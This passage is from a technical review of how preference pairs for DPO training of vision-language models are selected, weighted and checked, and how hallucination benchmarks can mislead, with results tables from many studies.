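The second-hardest quarter did best on seven of the twelve measures, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucination most. But the best quarter varies with the score and the test. The hardest quarter by CLIP's score had the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench, while the second-easiest quarter by LLaVA's score had the lowest rate on AMBER. Several of the differences are tiny. The clearest pattern is on Object HalBench with CLIP's score, where the two harder quarters were 8 to 11 points better than the two easier ones.

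They suggest that the hardest quarter falls behind because it contains mislabelled pairs, but they did not check any pairs against their images. Their accuracy figures make this plausible. LLaVA scored the rejected response higher in 36% of the BPO pairs, and CLIP did so in 23%. If the pairs were split into quarters by the signed gap, which the formula uses, the hardest quarter consists almost entirely of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. Some of these will be mislabelled. In others the scorer will be wrong, or LLaVA will have given a response a higher score because it was shorter or in LLaVA's own style.

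### Weighting compared with deletion

A simpler use of the scores is to delete the easiest pairs and run ordinary DPO on the rest. Qiu and colleagues tried three cut-offs on the BPO data.

| Training data | Object HalBench hallucination | POPE (F1) | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 43.3% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Without the easiest 10% | 39.0% | 84.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Without the easiest 25% | 38.3% | 84.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
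| Without the easiest 50% | 42.7% | 85.5 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| All pairs, with DA-DPO | 39.7% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO argues that weighting pairs is better than deleting them because deletion also discards useful variety. The results on general ability support this, particularly on SEED-Bench. On Object HalBench, deleting a tenth or a quarter of the pairs worked at least as well as weighting, going by the 39.7% that three of the paper's tables list for DA-DPO. The table for this comparison lists 37.7% for the same model, which would put weighting ahead.

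Deleting the easier half of the pairs in BPO did little damage apart from the drop on SEED-Bench, which suggests that those pairs add little. A builder with limited computing time could reasonably start by removing the easiest 10% to 25% of pairs, then test general ability before removing more.

Others remove pairs at both extremes. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model answer once with an enlarged view of the important part of the image and once with that part partly erased. They keep a pair only if both answers are fluent and the log-probability gap falls within a set range. In DAMA, Lu and colleagues drop the four pairs in each batch of 16 whose reward gaps lie farthest from the average. This reduced hallucination on Object HalBench from 13.3% to 12.0%. Filtering only one end gave 13.7% for one end and 23.6% for the other.

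### Text-only studies that favour easy pairs

*REAL* (2024) measured a pair's difficulty by how similar its two responses were in meaning. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues averaged a model's internal vectors over each response, without the prompt, and compared the two averages. They split HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of ranked conversations, into a half with similar responses and a half with dissimilar ones, and ran DPO on each. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those the same models gave before DPO.

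Llama 2 7B won 80% of the comparisons on helpfulness after training on dissimilar pairs, 78% after similar pairs and 76% after a random half of the pairs. On harmlessness, it won 72%, 66% and 67%. Dissimilar pairs gave the highest win rate in all six combinations of model and topic, but each win rate comes from only 100 prompts. The stated standard error of 0.042 to 0.045 implies a margin of error of about 7 points, not the 0.74 points printed in the paper. Similar pairs beat the random half in three of the six combinations, so there is little evidence that training on them made the models worse.

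A second experiment used Reddit posts, each with three comments that users had voted on. For each post, the researchers trained on the two most similar comments, the two most dissimilar, or two chosen at random. Llama 2 7B reached an average margin of 2.85 on the test data with similar comments, 3.18 with random ones and 3.28 with dissimilar ones. The best result, 3.65, came from grouping the comments into two clusters and taking the comment closest to the centre of each. With only three comments, this amounts to a mixture of dissimilar and random pairs.

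Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, defined a pair's difficulty by how well a model can learn it from other pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed its DPO loss on the other, then swapped the halves. They ran this process three times to get three loss values for each pair. A high average loss means that training on other pairs does not carry over to this one. The ranking by average loss closely matched the order in which models learned the pairs during training (a correlation of about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

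Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours longer answers, which can raise win rates. After correction for length, win rates still rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama, so length does not account for most of the improvement.

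In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two answers in each UltraFeedback pair, using scores that a language model had already given them. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of score gap and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The wider the gap, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2.

Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs, then applies ordinary fine-tuning to the chosen answers from the hard pairs, which have the narrowest gaps. The length-corrected win rate rose from 9.4% with DPO on all pairs to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

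The benefit depends on moving only the closest pairs from DPO to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on pairs with a gap below 0.5, about a tenth of the data, gave the 14.4%. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold to 1.5, which covers about half of the data, the rate fell to 3.8%, roughly the model's starting rate. Many pairs of medium difficulty are therefore useful in DPO, even in ranked text data.

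### Wrong labels or limited capacity

The text and image results may conflict because a small gap is more likely to reflect a wrong label in the text data. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain separately written, ranked answers, and a judge is most likely to misrank two answers when they are close in quality. When the rejected response is made by inserting errors into an answer, the builder knows the order before anyone scores the pair.

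REAL tested part of this explanation by having GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each set. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less often on similar pairs than on dissimilar ones. A disagreement can mean that the original label was wrong or that the two answers are equally good, and in either case DPO gains nothing useful from the pair.

The success of VaPR's closely matched pairs also fits this explanation. Nearly all of the pairs in its audit had the right label, so close wording is evidently not harmful in itself.

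Gao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. To test for wrong labels, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of a small curated dataset, and performance did not recover. This rules out only that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled. If a quarter of them were mislabelled, or 10% of the whole dataset, swapping every hard pair would correct that 10% but mislabel the other 30%.

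In a second test, Gao and colleagues used a reward model to find the pairs in UltraFeedback that seemed mislabelled, and reversed only those. Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1%, a much smaller gain than from removing the hard half. Unless the reward model missed most of the errors, wrong labels cannot explain the whole effect.

The best evidence for limited capacity comes from varying model size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the curated dataset, sorted from easy to hard. The 3B model performed best after the easiest 64% of the pairs and the 14B model after the easiest 81%. The labels were the same for both, so the larger model could apparently use pairs that were too hard for the smaller one. Consistent with this, a 7B model did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3B model.

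Both explanations are probably right in part. For multimodal models, capacity includes what the vision encoder can distinguish, which could be one reason false counts in VaPR did not reliably improve counting. No published experiment seems to have varied both the size of a multimodal model and the share of hard pairs together, so a builder has to test each model to find the right level of difficulty.

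MixDPO's use of fine-tuning may also transfer poorly to image data. In ranked text data, the chosen answer in a close pair is usually good enough to imitate, even if the other is slightly better. But when the rejected answer is made by inserting an error, fine-tuning on the chosen answer discards the false word that makes the pair useful. Fine-tuning on VaPR's chosen answers did more harm than good.

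### Finding mislabelled pairs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested mislabelled pairs with images in *VisualDeltas*. They had Qwen2.5-VL answer each question with the original image and again with the image shrunk to a tenth of its width and height. The first answer became the chosen response and the second the rejected one. One version of the dataset kept every pair, including those where the rejected answer was right or both were wrong. The other kept only pairs with a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one.

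They trained on three question sets in turn. The table shows the average accuracy over the three runs. WikiTQ contains questions about tables shown as images.

| Model and test | Before training | All pairs | Checked pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, WikiTQ | 66.4% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GQA | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, WikiTQ | 38.5% | 51.8% | 51.5% |

Checking the pairs improved the 7B model by about 2 points and made no real difference to the 3B model on WikiTQ. The check also removed pairs with a wrong chosen answer, so the gain is not due to better rejected responses alone. Unchecked pairs were still useful on average, which suggests that DPO can tolerate some wrong labels if most are right.

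For questions with a known short answer, this check takes little work and is worth doing. For descriptions, someone has to compare the responses with the image, and can use difficulty scores to choose which pairs to check first. If all of VaPR's roughly 900 faulty pairs were in the hardest quarter, 12% of that quarter would be faulty, four times the average rate. Builders should therefore audit a separate sample of the hardest pairs instead of relying on the average for the whole dataset.

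Some newer methods for text models try to correct labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the margin to estimate whether a pair's label is right, reversed or effectively a tie. It trains normally on pairs it judges correctly labelled, swaps the responses in those it judges reversed, and neutralises those it judges tied. *RE-PO* (2025) gives suspicious pairs less weight. In one UltraFeedback example, the prompt asks for the number of a category. Both answers give the correct number, but the chosen one then invents further problems and gets many of them wrong. RE-PO assigned a 3.7% probability to that label being right.

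These corrections could backfire on data meant to reduce hallucination. If a model is strongly biased toward answering "six planes", its margin on the pair may favor "six" even though that answer was correctly labeled as rejected. A method that relies on the margin might then reverse the label and train the model to hallucinate. For inserted errors, checking the label against the image is safer than relying on the margin.

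Similarity cut-offs have a related weakness. *S2H-DPO*, which trains models on questions about several images at once, includes prompts such as "Caption the image containing a peacock". The chosen response describes that image, while the rejected one comes from a captioning model asked to describe the images without being given a target. The researchers discard the quarter of these pairs whose responses are most similar, because the captioning model may have described the right image by chance. For the same reason, BDHS resamples responses that are too similar to the correct answer.

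Removing pairs whose responses are very similar makes sense when nobody has checked that the rejected response is wrong. The same rule would remove some of the best pairs first if it were applied to careful edits, because changing "four planes" to "six planes" hardly alters a sentence's meaning by most similarity measures.

### Ordering pairs from easy to hard

Curriculum learning keeps all the pairs but trains the model on the easy ones first. The evidence from text models is mixed. Pang and colleagues got better results from sorted pairs than from shuffled ones, but Gao and colleagues found that sorting made little difference once they had removed the hardest pairs.

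In S2H-DPO, sorting made results worse. Its questions have three levels. Level 1 questions ask about one image identified by number, level 2 questions require the model to combine information from several such images, and level 3 questions require it to find the relevant image itself. The table gives LLaVA-1.5 7B's average accuracy on three multi-image tests, which was 43.7% before training and 47.1% after training on level 1 alone.

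| Training in stages | Accuracy | Training in one stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, then 2 | 44.8% | Level 2 only | 48.1% |
| Level 1, then 3 | 44.2% | Level 3 only | 47.3% |
| Level 1, then 2 and 3 together | 45.6% | Levels 2 and 3 together | 46.5% |
| Level 1, then 2, then 3 | 45.6% | All three levels together | 49.0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both versions include all three levels. Mixing the levels scored 3.4 points higher than training on them in stages. The researchers suggest that starting with level 1 teaches the model to rely on the question to identify the right image, which fails when the model has to search for it. But every staged version also did worse than level 1 alone, so the additional rounds of training may have caused some of the drop.

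The levels grade the question rather than the rejected response, so even many of the level 3 responses may be easy to reject without seeing the images, since they often describe several images when the prompt asks about one. The result supports mixing kinds of question during training, but it provides little evidence on whether a model should see implausible errors before plausible ones. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions and chosen responses fixed and changing the rejected responses from "ninety planes" to "six planes" over the course of training.

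## Checking whether the pairs taught the model to look at the image

Difficulty scores estimate, before training, how much a model will learn from each pair. Tests during and after training can show what it learned. A falling loss is not enough to show that the model learned to use the image, because it can also lower the loss by avoiding long answers. Training curves are the easiest place to look for this problem. Benchmarks, control runs and tests on other datasets take more work but give stronger evidence.

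### Training curves

DPO software usually records reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on three sets of pairs with the same settings and compared the reward accuracy curves. The sets were 10,000 pairs from VaPR, 17,000 from POVID and 10,000 made with SIMA. In SIMA, the model answers each question twice, once with its most probable tokens and once with random sampling, and then judges its own answers.

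Reward accuracy quickly reached 100% with POVID and stayed near 50% with SIMA. With VaPR it rose gradually and never reached 100%.

They attribute the curves to the gap between the log-probabilities the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses. The gap was larger for POVID than for VaPR, and close to zero for SIMA. In their view, when the gap is near zero, the reference model no longer restrains the policy, so the policy overreacts to weak or noisy differences.

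The DPO formula does not support this. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, whatever its reference gap. To reach a margin of 5, the policy has to widen a gap of 20 nats to 25, or a gap of zero to 5. Both changes lower the loss equally, so the reference model restrains the policy just as much in both cases.

A large reference gap may still mean that the two responses differ in length or style. POVID's curve probably rose so fast because its rejected responses share such features. Most are longer than the chosen ones, so an update that makes long answers less probable raises the margin on most pairs at once. VaPR's false counts, colours and positions have less in common, so the model has to learn more of them separately.

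Duplicates explain part of SIMA's low curve. About a fifth of its pairs contain the same response twice, so their margin and gradient are always zero. If the software counts a zero margin as a failure, reward accuracy cannot exceed 80%, and a model that guessed on the other pairs would score 40%, so 50% would be slightly better than guessing. In many of the remaining pairs, the two responses were almost identical, and the model may have misjudged them.

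A model can have high reward accuracy and still prefer the rejected answers. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer, "six planes", over the chosen answer, "four planes", by 5 nats, and training shifts the difference by 2 nats toward "four planes". The pair counts as correct, but the policy still favours "six planes" by 3 nats. The model can also memorise pairs that it sees several times, so it is better to compute the curve on held-out pairs. Plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately also helps, because both can fall while reward accuracy rises.

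A fast rise to 100% is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one. If the false answers are plainly wrong to anyone who sees the image, a model that uses the image could also learn to reject them quickly.

### Transfer to other datasets

A shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from all three. The table shows how often the reward models based on LLaVA 1.5-7B scored the chosen response higher.

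| Training data | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Tested on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |

A reward model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. This one scored 12%, so reversing all its choices would give 88%. It had learned a feature that separates POVID's preferred and rejected responses well, but it favored the rejected ones.

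Traces of editing could plausibly be that feature, because they appear in the rejected response in POVID and the chosen one in RLHF-V. Reward models that learned to detect these traces in one dataset would fail on the other, as these two did.

Length probably contributed. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that the chosen response was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always picking the longer response would be right in less than a third of POVID's pairs, so length alone can push a score below 50%, though not as low as 12%.

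Training on POVID and RLHF-V together mostly removed the conflict. The LLaVA 1.5-7B reward model trained on both scored 76% on RLHF-V but only 53% on VLFeedback, so it had still learned little that applied to a third dataset.

The same shortcut may explain why reinforcement learning broke down when Amirloo and colleagues used a reward model trained on POVID. The policy's new answers are not edited copies of correct ones, so a reward model that detects edits cannot rank them reliably. Its scores then depend on incidental wording, and the policy changes its wording to score higher, whether or not its answers fit the image. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper does not analyse the collapsed answers.

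DPO on the same POVID pairs reduced hallucination. DPO trains on fixed answers, so it never rewards the policy for new text that exploits the flaw. Poor transfer is therefore a stronger reason against using a dataset to train a reward model than against using it for DPO.

Li and colleagues repeated the transfer test with a newer model, InternVL2-8B. The reward models built on it averaged 91.4% on the datasets they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The one trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% elsewhere, which is close to guessing. Transfer was therefore poor again, but the sharp reversal did not recur.

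### Shorter answers and object recall

Benchmarks test the model's answers directly, but a model can improve its hallucination rate by saying less. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image. If the model mentions ten objects per description, about 40% of its descriptions will contain a hallucination. If it mentions only five, the figure drops to about 23%, although the model is no more accurate about any object.

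The effect can be larger in practice because later parts of a description tend to be less reliable. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that as descriptions get longer, models mention fewer real objects and more absent ones.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced hallucination by adjusting the model's internal activity, but it also cut the average description from 61.1 to 29.6 words. Object recall, the share of annotated objects that the model mentions, fell from 78% to 70%. With both versions of the model limited to 64 tokens, the share of descriptions with a hallucination still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%, so brevity did not account for the whole improvement. However, the adjusted model's descriptions were still much shorter (27.9 words against 49.5).

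*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case. VTI, an existing method, lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 53% to 36%, but it also made the descriptions 18% shorter. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image did not improve. Comparing these two rates is a quick test, because the first depends heavily on description length and the second much less.

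Researchers therefore need to report object recall and answer length next to any hallucination rate. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) compares only settings that keep at least 95% of the original model's recall. LLaVA 1.6-7B mentions 68.1% of the annotated objects, so under that rule it would have to mention at least 64.7% after training. It would narrowly fail after DPO on the full RLHF-V dataset, where it mentioned 64.3% in Amirloo and colleagues' experiments.

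Recall computed from MSCOCO annotations covers only 80 types of object, so a model could leave out every colour, count and position without lowering its recall.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Amirloo and colleagues began to doubt the POPE benchmark when most of their models scored between 86% and 88% on it, even as other results improved. When they reviewed answers marked wrong, they disputed up to a fifth of the markings. They did not review answers marked right, so the share of bad labels across POPE may be different.

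*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured POPE's error rate by having two people relabel all 500 images. Of POPE's "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of its "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Typical mistakes included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and people in the background the original annotators had missed.

Most of the wrong labels in POPE are "yes" where the correct answer is "no", so the original labels inflate the scores of models that often answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the questions and ranked first of 17 models on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 44% and rose from twelfth to second.

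Preference training often makes a model say "yes" less. VaPR had this effect on LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose POPE score fell by half a point. Some small losses on POPE may therefore come from errors in its labels, which is easy to check by rescoring with the corrected labels.

Correcting POPE's labels does not make it much harder, and many models still get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, which has a similar format but harder "no" questions. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a newer test of object hallucination, includes an audit of 200 sampled test items. Reviewers confirmed 95.3% of the labels for objects present and 99.1% of those for objects absent, and agreed with the automatic grader on 95.5% of the answers.

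MMHal-Bench has a different weakness, which is that its judge, GPT-4, is not given the image and relies on a reference answer and a list of objects. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with the judge's scores on 21 of the 96 questions when comparing two models. In one case, the reference answer was that there were four people in the image. The model correctly answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children", but the judge marked the extra detail as a hallucination. In another, the model invented a side view of a backpack and the judge missed it.

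Giving the judge the image, as in MMHal-Bench-V, can reverse a result. With the text-only judge, training LLaVA 1.6-7B on BDHS responses written during training lowered its score from 2.95 to 2.80. With the judge that sees the image, the same training raised the score from 2.75 to 2.99. BDHS tends to make answers more detailed, and a text-only judge is likely to penalise the added detail.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar fault in tests of text-only question answering. It recommends telling judges to distinguish statements that contradict the reference from statements the reference does not mention. It also recommends checking any automatic judge against a small set of human labels before using it.

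Scores from different versions of a judge are not directly comparable. OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 that had judged some earlier results, so Wadhawan and colleagues rescored every model with one later version. Their evaluation cost about $800, more than twice what they spent on writing the rejected responses.

Object HalBench and CHAIR, an older measure that also uses MSCOCO annotations, can miss hallucinations. Amirloo and colleagues found examples with both and considered the measures too noisy to report, except for recall. A builder who relies on either should compare some of the descriptions with the images.

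### Control runs

To find out why a score changed, a builder needs control runs that each differ from the main run in only one respect, because even a sound benchmark cannot show the cause.

Dataset size is the simplest thing to control. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on full datasets, VLFeedback's 80,000 pairs beat POVID's 17,000 by 12.5 points on LLaVA-Bench. With 5,000 pairs from each, the lead shrank to 1.2 points. On MMHal-Bench-V, POVID scored higher with the full datasets (3.07 to 2.99) and slightly lower with equal-sized ones (2.93 to 3.00). A comparison of methods for writing rejected responses should therefore use the same number of pairs and, ideally, the same prompts and chosen responses.

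Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone tests whether the rejected ones matter. If it works as well as DPO, the rejected responses added little. In VaPR, fine-tuning on only the chosen responses made the models worse, so the rejected responses did matter.

#### Removing the images

The most direct control is to train a model on the same pairs without the images. This model receives only the text, so any accuracy above 50% on held-out pairs must come from the wording or from general knowledge. Li and colleagues ran this control with reward models based on InternVL2-8B.

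| Training and testing | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images in both | 100.0% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| With images in training only | 98.8% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Without images in either | 99.5% | 85.5% | 85.4% |

Removing the images made almost no difference to accuracy. A trained model can identify nearly all of POVID's false answers from the text alone, though they may look believable to a person. Accuracy stayed high even after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in the test data. They noticed that POVID's rejected answers often contain descriptive details unrelated to the question, and a model can learn to avoid such details.

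A text-only model should score close to 50% on pairs built from plausible corruptions. On pairs built from ranked answers, a score above that is partly legitimate, because a reader can often tell from the text alone that one answer is clearer or more helpful.

The reward models' reliance on text also predicted where they failed. Li and colleagues divided each unfamiliar dataset into pairs that the text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. The ordinary reward models, which had been trained with images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong.

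Their remedy is to train both models side by side and multiply each pair's loss in the main model by

$$
w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}}
$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $L_{\text{image}}$ is the main model's. If the text-only model finds a pair easy, with a loss of 0.05, and the main model's loss is 0.20, the weight is 0.2. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.4, the weight is 0.75. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that need the image.

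Reweighting raised the reward models' average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also made the models better at selecting answers. When the ordinary POVID reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the LLaVA-Bench score was 69.6, below the 73.3 that InternVL2-8B scored without selection. With the reweighted model, the score was 73.8. Li and colleagues tested the weighting only on reward models, so its effect in DPO is unknown.

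Builders can also remove the images from a benchmark. If preference training raises the score as much without the images as with them, the model has become better at guessing. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) added an image-removal test to a widely used evaluation toolkit and tried it on MMStar, whose 1,500 questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image. On 20.2% of the questions, the average accuracy of three models was the same with and without the image.

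That figure overstates the problem, because 17.0% of the questions still had equal accuracy when Degtiarev and colleagues randomly reassigned the image-free scores to other questions. Only about 3 percentage points therefore reflect a real pattern. On more than half of the questions with equal accuracy, all three models were wrong both with and without the image.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. Without images, GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions, compared with 20.5% for InternVL3-8B. A model that has learned to decline without an image would appear to depend more on images than one that guesses, so it is best to count refusals separately. The audit was also unreliable on yes-or-no questions like those in POPE, where guessing is right half the time, so it is better suited to multiple-choice tests.

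#### Testing general ability

Training on pairs that reduce hallucination can damage other skills, as when ordinary DPO on the BPO data caused large losses on SEED-Bench. The damage can grow with the amount of data. LLaVA 1.6-7B's score on MMVet fell from 43.9 to 43.4 after training on 5,000 POVID pairs and to 40.6 after training on all 17,000. Even with VaPR's closely matched pairs, Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, fell from 45.7 to 45.3 with 3,000 pairs, 45.1 with 10,000 and 44.9 with 30,000.

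Each of these declines is small enough to miss in a single run, so a builder should choose two or three general tests before training and run them at several dataset sizes.

### From symptoms to remedies

Most of the symptoms below have more than one possible cause. The table lists the fault in the pairs to look for first.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the pairs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy reaches 100% very early | Length, style or a tag separates the responses | Match length and style, remove tags, then train a text-only model to check |
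| Reward accuracy stays near 50% | Duplicates, near-copies or unreliable labels | Delete duplicates and check a sample of labels against the images |
| The margin grows but the chosen response becomes less probable | Responses that overlap too much for ordinary DPO, or longer rejected responses | Use a loss that protects the chosen response, and match lengths |
| A text-only model picks the chosen response far more than half the time | Implausible errors or telltale wording | Rewrite the errors, or give those pairs less weight |
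| Accuracy on another dataset falls below 50% | Traces of editing on one side only | Have the same model rewrite both responses, or add pairs of sampled answers |
| Hallucination falls along with answer length and recall | Rejected responses that are longer or more detailed | Balance lengths, and compare models at similar recall |
| The model answers "no" too often | Too many chosen responses that say "no" | Balance the "yes" and "no" answers |
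| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses works as well as DPO | Rejected responses that are too easy or unlike the model's own errors | Collect the model's errors and build pairs around them |
| Hallucination improves but general ability falls | Too many easy pairs, or too narrow a range of prompts | Remove the easiest 10% to 25%, vary the prompts and retest |
| Benchmark scores rise equally with and without images | Errors that general knowledge can rule out | Use false answers that are as likely as the true one without the image |
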